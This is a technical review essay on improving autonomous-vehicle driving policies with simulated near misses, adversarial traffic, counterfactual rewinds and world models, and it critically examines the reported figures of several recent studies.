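On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million short drives in natural traffic, and about once in 310 with the trained vehicles. Estimating its crash rate to the same precision took 190 million drives in natural traffic and 91,000 with the trained vehicles, about 2,100 times fewer. The saving is smaller than the 20,000-fold rise in crashes because the crashes are weighted unevenly, so the faster test needed roughly 290 of them to reach the precision that 30 equally weighted crashes would give. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also used the method on two test tracks, including Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban track, with a real car reacting to virtual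 vehicles.

All of this made testing faster, but it trained only the traffic, not the car. The researchers noted that the near misses it produced could speed up the car's training, and they left that for later work.

### The Michigan near-miss study

A 2026 study in *Nature Communications* took up that idea. Training on simulated near misses together with crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. Henry Liu, the director of Mcity and a co-author of the 2023 study, said near misses were a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. The method generates and prioritizes "high-value" training situations, according to *Self-driving cars* from the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, which helped fund the study. The code is probably the package *Software for "Breaking through safety performance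 stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024), whose title suggests that the team applied the editing of drives to the car's own training.

The university's account doesn't define "safety performance" or give the baseline for the 90% improvement. Suppose a policy crashes in 100 of every 1,000 dangerous encounters, further training on crashes alone reduces that to 20, and training on both crashes and near misses reduces it to 10. The final policy would crash 90% less often than the original and 50% less often than the one trained further on crashes alone, and only the 50% reduction would be due to the near misses. A photo caption in the same account gives the figure as "up to 90%", which would make 90% the best of several results.

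Mcity's *Self-driving cars* (2026) attributes the 90% reduction to testing at the track. It doesn't give the number of runs or specify whether the other vehicles were virtual. Track tests are slow, so the number of crashes may well be small. If the figure came from ten crashes before and one after, over equal numbers of runs, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

The thousand-to-one ratio also depends on a definition of "near miss" that the university doesn't give. The ratio falls between NHTSA's for near-crashes and FHWA's much higher one for traffic conflicts. Mixing crashes and near misses in their natural proportions would make the training set 99.9% near misses, so the weight given to each presumably matters a great deal.

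### The seesaw problem

Liu described a "seesaw problem" in which developers train a policy on variations of one failure, and later another side of the same problem turns up, or a failure the policy never had before. He said developers can respond with a new network design, which is slow and expensive, or with different training data. Their instinct is to add many crashes, and he argued that near misses are valuable too because the vehicle got through them successfully.

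Including near misses could help prevent a policy from developing new failures as it corrects old ones. Suppose a policy hits a car that cuts in, and training on the crash teaches it to brake harder. In a similar encounter with a lorry close behind, the policy had previously escaped by braking gently. Unless the dataset includes near misses, it leaves out that encounter, and nothing in the training discourages the policy from braking hard there too. The university doesn't report how many new failures appeared with and without near misses, which would directly test this explanation.

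*SEAL* (2024) compared policies trained against different simulated attackers and found that they crashed less but left the road more often. In three sets of tests, training against an attacker called CAT cut crashes by 10 to 16 percentage points compared with training without an attacker. But it also raised the share of drives in which the car left the road by 15 to 18 points, so the policy completed no more drives than before. Training against SEAL's own attacker cut crashes by 10 to 14 points and raised road departures by only 2 to 4. The choice of dangerous traffic can evidently affect how severe the side effects are.

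An earlier paper, *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024), also keeps training the attackers. It alternates between training the policy and training the vehicles around it. The attackers are trained to cause near misses instead of collisions, on the theory that a learner improves most against an opponent slightly better than itself. Because they train again after each change to the policy, they may also find weaknesses that the change created.

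### From a failure to a training example

A simulator can return to any saved moment, so a policy's own failures are especially informative. Researchers usually rewind to a point before the failure, try other actions, keep those that succeed, and train the policy to prefer them to the actions it took. World Engine also started from its policy's failures, but it mainly varied the surrounding traffic.

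In the braking example, a policy that waits 1 s before braking hits the stopped vehicle. If the simulator goes back to the half-second mark, when the gap is 22.5 m, braking at once stops the car with 3.75 m to spare, while waiting another half second ends in a crash. The two attempts differ only in that decision, so the crash can be attributed to the extra delay.

Going back only to the 1 s mark would be useless, because the car needs 18.75 m to stop and has only 15 m left. Going back ten seconds earlier would be too far, because the stopped vehicle is then 180 m away and the car can avoid it by braking immediately, braking five seconds later or changing lane. Since all these attempts succeed, none of them shows which later decision caused the crash.

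*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) illustrates how much depends on timing. Among 300 simulated drives of a commercial lorry's planner, the study found nine collisions. It classed four as unavoidable, because preventing them would have taken braking harder than 7 m/s², and five as failures of the planner. The braking a vehicle needs is

closing speed² / (2 × gap).

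In the braking example, the required deceleration is 3.75 m/s² at the start and 7.5 m/s² after a one-second delay. The same crash can look avoidable or unavoidable depending on which moment is used for the calculation, so a crash caused by a policy's late reaction could be mistaken for an unavoidable one. Developers would need to check earlier moments before discarding a crash as useless for training.

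Scenes where a crash can be avoided seem to make better training material, though the evidence is thin. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), policies trained on replayed traffic crashed in 18.7% of tests, those trained against ordinary attackers in 16.0%, and those trained against attackers restricted to solvable scenes in 14.8%. The spread between training runs was up to 2.7 points, so the difference between the two kinds of attacker could be chance. Training on solvable scenes also took 27% fewer steps to reach a given crash rate.

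### FixDrive and the choice of moment

In *FIXDRIVE*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) directly varied which moment was chosen, although their system neither rewinds a drive nor retrains a policy. FixDrive works with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. After Apollo breaks a rule, FixDrive gives GPT-4 two pictures of the recorded drive, one from the moment of the violation and one from a "near-miss" moment shortly before. GPT-4 then writes a new driving rule, such as keeping a larger gap when another vehicle is within 10 m.

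A threshold δ determines the near-miss moment. At each step, FixDrive calculates how far the car is from breaking the rule, and it picks the first step at which that margin is no greater than δ. For a speed limit of 60 km/h and a threshold of 5, this is the moment the car reaches 55 km/h. For collisions, the margin is essentially the distance in metres to the nearest object. The researchers tried seven thresholds on eight scenes in which Apollo regularly failed:

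| Threshold δ | Scenes repaired |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 8 |
| 5 | 5 of 8 |
| 10 | 7 of 8 |
| 15 | 8 of 8 |
| 20, 25 or 30 | 6 of 8 |

With a very low threshold, the two pictures are nearly the same and the car is already in trouble. With a high one, the earlier picture may show nothing wrong. The results fit this explanation, but two scenes account for the whole decline above 15. In one, Apollo failed to give way at a junction, and in the other it got stuck behind a stationary vehicle. Even at the best threshold, only 30% and 15% of GPT-4's attempts at these scenes worked, so some of the failures at other thresholds may have been due to chance. The researchers also chose 15 because it did best, apparently on the same eight scenes.

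The 15 m distance would not carry over to a method that rewinds, because no fixed distance or fixed time is right at every speed. In the braking example, the car travels at 15 m/s, so restarting it 15 m from the stopped vehicle guarantees a crash. At 5 m/s, the same distance leaves three seconds and plenty of room. FixDrive avoids the problem of restarting too close because its new rule applies from the start of the next drive.

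### CounterPlay

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own expectations to choose the moment. It starts with a policy trained by self-play, in which one network drives all the simulated vehicles and learns from their encounters. The policy had already trained on 100 billion steps of driving, and further self-play barely helped. Most of its remaining failures were timeouts, in which it kept giving way and did not reach its goal.

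The policy comes with a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. CounterPlay looks back over roughly the six seconds before a failure and finds the highest estimate, V_max, and the estimate at the failure, V_f. It then restarts from the latest saved moment at which the estimate was at least

V_max − 0.5 × (V_max − V_f).

If the estimate peaked at 0.8 and had fallen to 0.2 by the failure, the restart begins from the last saved moment with an estimate of 0.5 or above, when the situation had started to go wrong but the estimate had fallen no more than halfway.

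From there, the policy tries again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, which it can do because its network takes a description of the desired style as an input. The other vehicles react to each attempt. CounterPlay keeps an attempt only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road, unless that vehicle did so at least as early in a rerun with the original style. It then repeats the successful attempt with new random numbers to check that it didn't succeed by luck. About 41% of the searches produced an acceptable attempt, and 88% of those passed the repeat. Finally, the policy learns to drive that way when set to its normal style.

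The tests used 1,000 recorded situations with a lot of interaction between vehicles, each with eight kinds of simulated traffic. A drive scores zero if the car misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road, and otherwise up to 100 for comfort and lane keeping. Every version in the table except the original was given one billion further steps.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 58.53 |
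| More self-play | 58.69 |
| Full CounterPlay | 66.61 |
| Restart always 1 s before failure | 62.83 |
| Restart always 3 s before failure | 65.21 |
| Restart always 5 s before failure | 64.58 |
| Retries in the original style only | 59.84 |
| Successful retries used for reward training instead of imitation | 61.40 |
| No repeat to rule out luck | 66.20 |

Restarting 1 s before the failure was clearly worse than restarting earlier. Restarting 5 s before was slightly worse than 3 s, but the difference could be due to chance. A fixed three-second rewind achieved about four-fifths of the full method's gain over additional self-play, so the critic helps but isn't essential. Changing the driving style mattered much more. Rewinding without that change gained little, presumably because the policy mostly repeated its mistake.

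Skipping the repeat raised the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.57% to 3.1% but hardly changed the overall score, so an overall score can be a poor guide to crashes.

Wei and colleagues tested each policy on 8,000 drives and reported results separately for drives the original policy had completed and drives it had failed. These results give a rough count of how many failures each method fixed and how many it created. More self-play fixed about 220 failed drives but spoiled about 200 successful ones, for almost no net gain. CounterPlay fixed about 1,110 and spoiled about 270, so it fixed about four times as many as it spoiled.

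Around 850 of the repaired drives had been timeouts. Each drive lasts only 9.1 s and the goal comes from a recorded drive, so in some timeouts the car may have been only a few seconds late. Of the roughly 300 drives in which the original policy had caused a collision, CounterPlay repaired about 118 and ordinary self-play about 91, a modest difference given the variation between training runs. The evidence that CounterPlay reduces hesitation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevents crashes.

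### More assertive or more skilful?

A hesitant policy will complete more drives if it simply becomes bolder. Wei and colleagues tested this by changing the style setting of each policy without further training:

| Policy | Style setting | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | normal | 58.53 | 3.75% |
| Original | aggressive | 69.85 | 4.38% |
| More self-play | normal | 58.69 | 2.17% |
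| More self-play | aggressive | 69.49 | 3.12% |
| CounterPlay | normal | 66.61 | 2.57% |
| CounterPlay | halfway | 73.55 | 1.79% |
| CounterPlay | aggressive | 73.60 | 1.92% |

Switching the original policy to "aggressive" took no training and gained 11 points, more than CounterPlay gained at the normal setting, but it led to more collisions. CounterPlay's advantage is clearer at the bolder settings, where it scored higher and caused fewer collisions than the other policies. At the normal setting, more self-play led to slightly fewer collisions than CounterPlay did.

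Aggressive retries still account for much of the improvement. With only aggressive retries, the score was 65.75, less than a point below the full method's, and the at-fault collision rate was 3.06%. The other four styles seem to have mainly made the policy safer. Cautious retries alone gave a score of 57.02, lower than the original policy's.

CounterPlay's filter protects other vehicles during training, but the researchers did not measure how the finished policy affected the vehicles around it. A bolder car could avoid collisions itself while forcing others to brake or swerve. The researchers leave that measurement to future work, along with testing the method on a second starting policy.

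### RefineDrive

In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) correct failures without rewinding. Their policy, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, plans a four-second path from a front camera image, the car's current state and its recent movement. They ran it on NAVSIM's training scenes and collected the plans that caused a collision or left the road. For each one, a program searched a bank of human paths for a close match that would be safe in the same scene, starting with paths of a similar shape.

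The nearest safe path can be a better training target than what the human driver did in that scene, because a bad plan may be mostly right. If the policy planned to pass a parked lorry and would have clipped it, the nearest safe path passes slightly wider, whereas the human may have stopped to let someone through. Copying the human would then teach the policy to abandon a reasonable manoeuvre.

During this stage, the model receives the failed plan and learns to write a short diagnosis followed by the corrected path. The diagnosis comes from the simulator and includes facts such as when the collision happens and with what, so it avoids explanations that a language model might invent. On the road, the model would plan without writing a diagnosis.

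Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of

2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P,

where F is 1 for a plan that avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the road and passes the time-to-collision check, and 0 otherwise. S is a safety score between 0 and 1 that rises with the margin and with how late any violation comes. P is progress. An unsafe plan earns at most 1 and a safe one at least 2. Unlike the PDM Score, this reward also reflects how close an unsafe plan came to being safe, and how wide a safe plan's margin was.

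| Further training | No at-fault collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Nearby corrections | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Nearby corrections, then PDM Score as reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| New reward only | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Human paths as corrections, then new reward | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
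| Nearby corrections, then new reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Most of the four-point improvement came from reinforcement learning. The new reward by itself brought the score to 91.2, and learning from corrected failures added half a point. Using nearby paths as corrections instead of the human's own path made hardly any difference to the score.

The effect is larger in the separate columns. Training with the new reward alone made the policy get further but collide more often, even though every safe plan earns a higher reward than every unsafe one. One likely reason is that F treats leaving the road and hitting something as equally bad, so the policy could gain by staying on the road more often even if it had a few more collisions. Adding the nearby corrections raised the collision figure (higher is safer) from 97.8 to 98.7, equivalent to about 110 of the 12,146 test scenes,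 but reduced progress by 1.6 points. Human paths gave more progress and less safety. These two policies have almost the same PDM Score, though a passenger might not consider them equally good.

Removing the written diagnosis while keeping the same corrected paths lowered the final score from 91.7 to 91.3. The diagnosis could be helping, but the study gives only one result per version and doesn't show how much the score varies between training runs.

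### Training and testing in the same simulator

RefineDrive used NAVSIM's simple simulation to find the policy's failures, check its corrections, compute most of its reward and score the result. The test scenes were new, so the policy did not just memorise answers. But the simulation moves other road users along their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a plan that works only because the driver behind never reacts will pass in both training and testing.

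CounterPlay partly addresses this concern. Its policy learned among copies of itself, and the tests included traffic from rule-based drivers, a separately trained traffic model and recorded human movements. The gain over further self-play was 8.7 to 10 points in those three kinds of traffic and as low as 5.7 among vehicles driven by the original policy. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the other vehicles driving like the policy. All the traffic was simulated, though, and the recorded vehicles could not react to the policy's driving.

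*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trained three driving models over five rounds on situations in which a vehicle blocks the view ahead. Two of them improved in open-loop tests, mainly by slowing down before they reached the obstruction, and kept their existing abilities. These gains did not always carry over to closed-loop tests, where a model's driving affects what happens next. Two rounds of closed-loop training then helped all three complete the situations. Since gains from one kind of simulated test can disappear in another, gains in simulation could also disappear on real roads.

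Researchers can check a simulator against crash records before training a policy in it. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* did this for a roundabout, where simulated traffic crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km and real traffic crashed 1.21 times. The mix of crash types and severities also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. The agreement is impressive for such rare events, but it concerns human drivers interacting with one another. A policy that has learned to pull out sooner creates encounters that those records may not contain, and the simulator could mispredict how the other driver responds even if its overall crash rate is right.

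## Tests of whether synthetic counterfactuals are right

A simulator with a realistic crash rate can still teach a policy the wrong lesson from a particular scene. It may predict the wrong outcome for an action, or attribute the outcome to the wrong cause. It may also show dangerous behaviour far more often than it happens on the road, or produce crashes that no driver could have avoided.

### Wrong outcomes for reckless actions

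Video world models learn mostly from footage of safe driving. Suppose someone gives such a model the view from a car and a planned path that runs off the road into a wall. Nearly every car in the training data stayed on the road, so the model may generate a video in which the car stays on the road instead of following the path. A reward based on that video would teach the policy that steering at the wall is harmless.

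Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, tried to fix this by adding reckless driving from a simulator. They trained a world model on 4 million clips of online driving video, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA. In about half of the CARLA clips, a competent program drove for one second, then a second program drove dangerously for four, for example by swerving, forcing a lane change, or disabling the brakes and accelerating into the car in front. These dangerous clips made up only about 1% of the training clips.

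The researchers first tested the model on 540 Waymo recordings that were not in its training data. They had it generate video of the car following the path the human had driven, and a separate network estimated the car's path from that video.

| Video | Average error in the path |
|---|---|
| Vista, an earlier world model | 1.89 |
| ReSim without the simulator clips | 1.18 |
| ReSim | 0.86 |
| The real recording | 0.58 |

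The last row is the error of the measuring network itself. Above that floor, the simulator clips removed roughly half of the remaining error.

All of these paths were safe, though. There are no recordings of what would have happened on a reckless path, so the researchers asked 15 people 40 questions each, comparing videos from three models. ReSim got the most votes, both for realism and for following the requested path. The vote is decent evidence that ReSim follows reckless paths, but weak evidence that it gets the consequences right. People can see whether a car left the road when it was supposed to, but they can't tell by eye whether a one-second delay would end in a stop or in an impact at 6.7 m/s.

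Yang and colleagues also trained a network to score the videos, using the penalties that CARLA records for collisions and other faults. They tested it on 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two driving policies had failed and the other had succeeded. Judging from the published scores, the system picked the better plan in about 78% of scenes with the simulator clips and 74% without them. Random guessing would get 50%. The difference of about 14 scenes between the two versions could be chance.

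An error in one scene out of five is a serious problem for a training reward, because reinforcement learning favours any plan that scores well, including those the system overrates. Speed is another obstacle. ReSim needs two minutes on a data-centre chip to generate four seconds of video, so a million such clips would take one chip nearly four years. The ReSim paper leaves training a policy inside the simulator to future work.

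### Losing the event that made a recording useful

Even a world model that handles every action well can wrongly predict how a particular near miss would have changed. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that emerges from a side street, where someone wants to know what would have happened if the ego vehicle had accelerated. The usual procedure gives the world model the new path and the video up to the moment of the change. The other car had not yet emerged at that moment, so the video does not show it.

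Suppose that cars in this position pull out one time in ten. A perfect world model would then show the car pulling out in a tenth of its videos. But in this episode the car did pull out, and unless its driver would have reacted to the ego vehicle's acceleration, it should do so in every video. The two questions are

usual prediction: p(video | history, new action)

counterfactual: p(video under the new action | history, what the camera recorded next).

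To answer the second question, one must infer the situation from the whole recording, change the action, and then predict again. Oh and Lee drew the same distinction for language models.

The usual prediction has some value for training, because over many junctions it would show cars pulling out about as often as they really do. But developers select near misses because something dangerous happened in them. If the world model leaves out that danger, the policy learns that accelerating past that side street was safe.

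Real driving never shows what would have happened if the car had acted differently, so the researchers built 186 test cases in CARLA, where they could run the same scene again. The runs in each case share a history of 1.5 s, and the model predicts the next second. The researchers recorded one run with the original driving, one in which the ego vehicle sped up, slowed down or stopped (the true answer), and one with the same change but without the event. A generated video scores 0 if it resembles the run without the event and 1 if it matches the true answer.

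| World model | Procedure | All cases | Car from a side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | usual | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Vista | with the rest of the recording | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DrivingWorld | usual | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| DrivingWorld | with the rest of the recording | 0.67 | 0.74 |

With the usual procedure, both models produced videos closer to the run in which nothing happened. The remedy needs no training. Software estimates the distance to each recorded pixel and calculates what the camera would have seen from its new position. The world model fills in only what the recording does not show. Moving the recorded pixels produced nearly all of the gain in the score, and the filling-in mainly made the pictures cleaner.

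One of the study's own controls shows that the score detects whether a certain kind of event takes place but barely distinguishes the right event from a similar one. When Zhang and colleagues moved pixels from a different case with a similar event, the scores were 0.62 and 0.64, against 0.66 and 0.67 for the right case. A second measure, visual difference from the true video, did distinguish them, at about 0.56 with the wrong case and 0.23 to 0.26 with the right one.

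Neither world model had trained on CARLA's images, so some of their failures may come from unfamiliar graphics. Errors in the estimated distances also make the images worse, much as World Engine's images get worse away from the recorded path. The most important limit for training is the short horizon. The other road users follow a script, which is reasonable for about a second, but a pedestrian who would have stopped for a slowing car keeps walking. In the braking example, a driver who waits one second hits the stopped vehicle about 2.4 s after the start, well outside the tested period. The benchmark also brings the ego vehicle to a "full stop" from one frame to the next, which no car can do. The benchmark tests whether the right things are in view, but it doesn't test braking or collisions.

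### Wrong causes

In records of driving, hard braking and crashes tend to occur together, because drivers brake hard when they are in danger. The following numbers are invented, but the pattern is common:

| Encounters | Crashes with hard braking | Crashes without hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 of 900 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Ordinary | 0 of 990 | 0 of 98,010 |
| All | 90 of 1,890 (4.8%) | 50 of 98,110 (0.05%) |

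Across all encounters, crashes are more than 90 times as common when drivers brake hard, but in dangerous encounters, hard braking prevents four out of five crashes. A system that did not account for how dangerous each encounter was would advise drivers not to brake.

A causal graph shows which quantities influence which. Here it would have arrows from danger to braking, from danger to crashes and from braking to crashes. An expert can draw the arrows, or a program can estimate them from data. In *Causal Structure Learning Assumptions Shape Counterfactual Safety*, Avilés, Gracia and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of finding the arrows for a simulated car on a two-lane track.

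Their model of driving has only seven yes-or-no facts, which describe the car's lane and whether the spaces around it are free, and six possible actions. That gives 768 combinations, of which the researchers labelled 288 as likely collisions. For each combination, they gave the system a coming collision as a fact and had it compute which action would make the collision least likely. The system uses two copies of the causal model, one for what happened and one for the changed action, with the same hidden circumstances in both. In a simplified example, the car is cruising towards a vehicle ahead, and keeping a safe distance instead lowers the probability of a collision to about 0.001.

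The table shows the results with all the training data. Several actions can tie for safest, so most questions produce more than one recommendation.

| How the program found the arrows | Safe recommendations | Unsafe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step search, with implausible arrows forbidden by experts | 1,784 | 0 |
| The same search without restrictions | 1,253 | 0 |
| Statistical tests of which facts are related (PC-Stable) | 1,924 | 37 |
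| Other statistical tests, followed by the search (MMPC) | 2,400 | 2,208 |

The last method drew no arrows to or from the collision, so changing the action made no difference to the predicted outcome, and all six actions tied in all 768 questions. PC-Stable went wrong in 12 questions, where it drew the arrow from the collision to the action. In such a model the collision causes the action, so choosing another action cannot prevent the collision.

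Avilés and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge can make the advice substantially safer, but their results support a narrower conclusion. The experts' restrictions mainly produced more safe options, which would help if the first choice were blocked. Even the unrestricted search gave no unsafe advice. It drew some strange arrows, such as one from a vehicle on one side of the car to a vehicle on the other, but it kept the path from action to collision.

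Real driving policies seldom contain an explicit graph, and the graph in this experiment has no speeds or distances. But all four methods worked from the same data, so the experiment is still a useful warning that a model can fit its data reasonably well and give useless answers about what to do.

### Changing one vehicle

When a generator alters all the traffic at once, it is hard to work out which change caused a crash. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start from a safe recording and look for the one vehicle whose caution seems to have kept it safe. For vehicles with crossing paths, they rank candidates by

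relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5).

For example, a van that would reach the crossing point 1.5 s after the ego vehicle, at a relative speed of 10 m/s, scores 5. A lorry that would arrive 5.5 s after the ego vehicle, at a relative speed of 12 m/s, scores 2, so CounterScene changes the van. A second formula, based on closing speed and distance, covers vehicles in the same lane.

A diffusion model then generates paths for everyone step by step. During this process, CounterScene pulls the van towards the crossing point. In the second half it also shrinks the target gap between the arrival times, to

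original gap × (1 − p),

where p is the completed fraction of the process. The van's gap of 1.5 s becomes 0.75 s at the halfway point and 0.15 s at 90%. The other road users respond as the model predicts.

In tests on 100 scenes from nuScenes, 22.7% of the scenes CounterScene generated contained a collision at horizons of 8–10 s. The paper highlights its comparison with CCDiff, at 12.3%, but another earlier method, STRIVE, reached 15.3%. CounterScene's vehicles also stayed closer to their recorded paths, deviating by 1.88 m on average, compared with 2.09 m for CCDiff and 2.72 m for STRIVE. These small deviations don't show that a real driver would behave that way. For every method, the researchers generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous, so a typical version would crash less often.

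They also tested changing only how they chose the vehicle. Their formula led to collisions in 11.0% of scenes and a random choice in 10.0%, too small a difference to be meaningful with 100 scenes. However, paths moved less from the recording with the formula (0.72 m) than with a random choice (1.02 m). Picking a suitable vehicle seems to make the crash less contrived, without clearly making it more likely.

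Jing and colleagues call this selection causal, but the formula measures only speed and timing. A direct test would be to change each nearby vehicle in turn and record which changes end in a crash. Jing and colleagues propose the scenes for evaluating driving policies, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn more from these scenes than from cruder attacks.

### Wrong frequencies

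Avilés and colleagues copied each of the 288 unsafe combinations 2,500 times to give their programs enough collisions to learn from. Collisions then made up 39% of the examples. That is harmless on a toy track, but a driving policy trained on such a mixture may learn to overestimate the risk of a collision at junctions.

Suppose a car is waiting in a side road, and the policy can slow down or keep its speed. Slowing down carries a penalty of 1 for lost time. If the policy keeps its speed and the car pulls out, the average penalty is 200, since some of these encounters end in a crash and the rest in hard braking. The car pulls out once in 1,000 passes in real traffic, but half the time in the training set.

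| | Real traffic | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the car pulls out | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of keeping speed | 0.2 | 100 |
| Cost of slowing down | 1 | 1 |
| Better action | keep speed | slow down |

The policy trained on the attacks learns to slow down for every waiting car. This may partly explain why World Engine's policy lost so much progress when it trained on synthetic replays.

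Reweighting corrects the mixture by giving each example the weight

probability in real traffic / probability in the training set.

An example in which the car pulls out gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and one in which it stays put gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In a set of 1,000 examples, the 500 attacks then count as much as one example, and the other 500 as much as 999. The expected cost of keeping speed becomes

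(500 × 0.002 × 200) / 1,000 = 0.2,

which is the value in real traffic. The attacks were still worth generating. Their average cost now rests on 500 examples, whereas 1,000 real passes would have supplied about one.

The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of the real frequency. In this example, slowing down becomes the better choice once the car pulls out more than once in 200 passes. If the true rate were one in 100 but the weights were based on one in 1,000, the policy would drive past too fast. Crash reports cannot supply the true rate because they leave out uneventful passes.

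Feng and colleagues used the same ratio to calculate a crash rate from crashes under attack. An earlier paper from this line of work, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), also used it to find interesting tests. A test with a very small ratio is one the attackers had to force, and it usually contains an unusual attack. The ratio could also help screen a training set for behaviour that hardly ever happens.

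Another approach is to simulate traffic in which dangerous driving occurs at the right rate from the start. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* does this with NeuralNDE, a roundabout simulator with three components. The first is a network trained on recorded traffic that predicts what every vehicle will do over the next 0.4 s. By itself, it causes far too many crashes because its training data contains few dangerous moments. A second network therefore corrects moves that would lead to a conflict. The third component leaves some dangerous moves uncorrected, with a probability that the researchers adjusted until the simulated crashes matched the real ones.

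The close match in crash rates, 1.25 against 1.21 per 10,000 km, is less surprising because the adjustment targeted both the rate and the mix of crash types. Measurements that nobody tuned would be better evidence. The simulation also matched the distances between vehicles in close encounters, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next entering it. The researchers don't list these among the targets, although the recorded traffic used to train the first network presumably contained many such encounters.

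The right frequency also depends heavily on the place. This roundabout, in Ann Arbor, had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Driving inside it produced almost 200 times as many crashes over the same distance as the researchers' average for human drivers, which was about one crash per million miles. A policy suited to the roundabout's drivers would be far too cautious on most roads.

### Wrong difficulty

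Some generated attacks make a crash unavoidable. In the braking example, the car travels at 15 m/s and needs 18.75 m to stop. If an attacker cuts in and stops 15 m ahead, with no room to swerve, the car crashes whatever it does from then on.

The policy can't learn from this scene how to avoid the crash, but it may learn to drive too slowly. A car travelling below about 13.4 m/s could have stopped within 15 m, so if such attacks are common in training, a policy can avoid the penalty by always driving more slowly, even on roads where 15 m/s is reasonable. *From Attacks to Curricula* attributes both this excessive caution and the collapse of training runs to unsolvable scenes.

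Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, set an upper limit on how aggressive an attacker can be. Their limit is the largest feasible region, the set of situations from which at least one way of driving stays safe. They define a number h that is −1 while the car keeps a minimum distance from everyone else and positive when it doesn't. The value of a situation is

V = the lowest, over all ways of driving, of the highest h that ever occurs.

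Some way of driving keeps the distance throughout exactly when V is zero or less. In the braking example, ignoring the extra distance, the boundary of the region is at a gap of 18.75 m, so 30 m is inside and 15 m is outside. This condition is another form of the safety limit that also accounts for steering.

Nobody can try every way of driving, so a network estimates V from safe and unsafe drives by several policies. The attackers then train in CARLA. While the car stays inside the region, an attacker is rewarded for getting in the way. Once the car leaves it, the training favours moves that let the car back in. The table shows how one driving policy fared against three kinds of attacker in two simulated towns. "Infeasible" is the share that the network classed as having no safe way out.

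| Attacker | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Fixed penalty for leaving the region | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

FREA's attackers caused far fewer collisions, but they still caused more near misses than ordinary traffic did. This is the desired result, though a generally milder attacker could also produce it. The infeasible shares are harder to interpret. In Town05, the fixed penalty cut collisions by more than two-thirds but hardly changed the infeasible share. With FREA, the network still classed 31% as infeasible, though only 5% ended in a collision. This must be partly because h requires a minimum distance, so "infeasible" does not mean that a crash was certain. The network may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that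 its estimates changed with the training settings, which they attributed to too little data. They tested driving policies on FREA's scenes but did not train any on them.

*From Attacks to Curricula* uses a rule-based driver, instead of the learned boundary, to test whether generated scenes can be solved. Further training makes the generator produce more of the kind of scene that this driver can get through. A successful drive shows that the scene has a solution in that simulator, but a better driver might get through scenes where this one fails, so the method may throw away some of the hardest useful scenes.

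A solvable scene can still be too hard for a policy to learn from early in training. Suppose a policy tries each scene ten times and learns by comparing the attempts. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, all ten fail about 90% of the time, leaving no success to compare with the failures. If it succeeds in half of them, all ten fail in only about one scene in 1,000. The best difficulty therefore changes as the policy improves. *From Attacks to Curricula* predicts the current policy's chance of success in each scene and favours scenes that match its ability. With both parts of the method, training took up to 40.6% fewer steps than with the baselines.

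GA2AD, a system from Harbin Institute of Technology in China, also adapts the difficulty. Liu, Ci and Xu (2026), in *HIT Team Led by Prof. Yusheng Ci and Prof. Ci Liang Makes ...*, describe how it works. It estimates the risk from each nearby vehicle and from the surroundings as a whole, keeps the attacks within a suitable range of intensity, and changes the difficulty as the driving policy's abilities develop. They report these changes in simulation:

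| | Normal traffic | Traffic with attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −69.31% | −55.24% |
| Jerk, a measure of abrupt driving (95th percentile) | −21.23% | −42.35% |

Average speed fell only slightly, which is encouraging because a policy that had only become more cautious would probably have slowed down a lot. The university's account does not give the baseline for these percentages. If the baseline was the same policy trained without attackers, the gains could come from training against any attackers, with the adaptive difficulty adding little.

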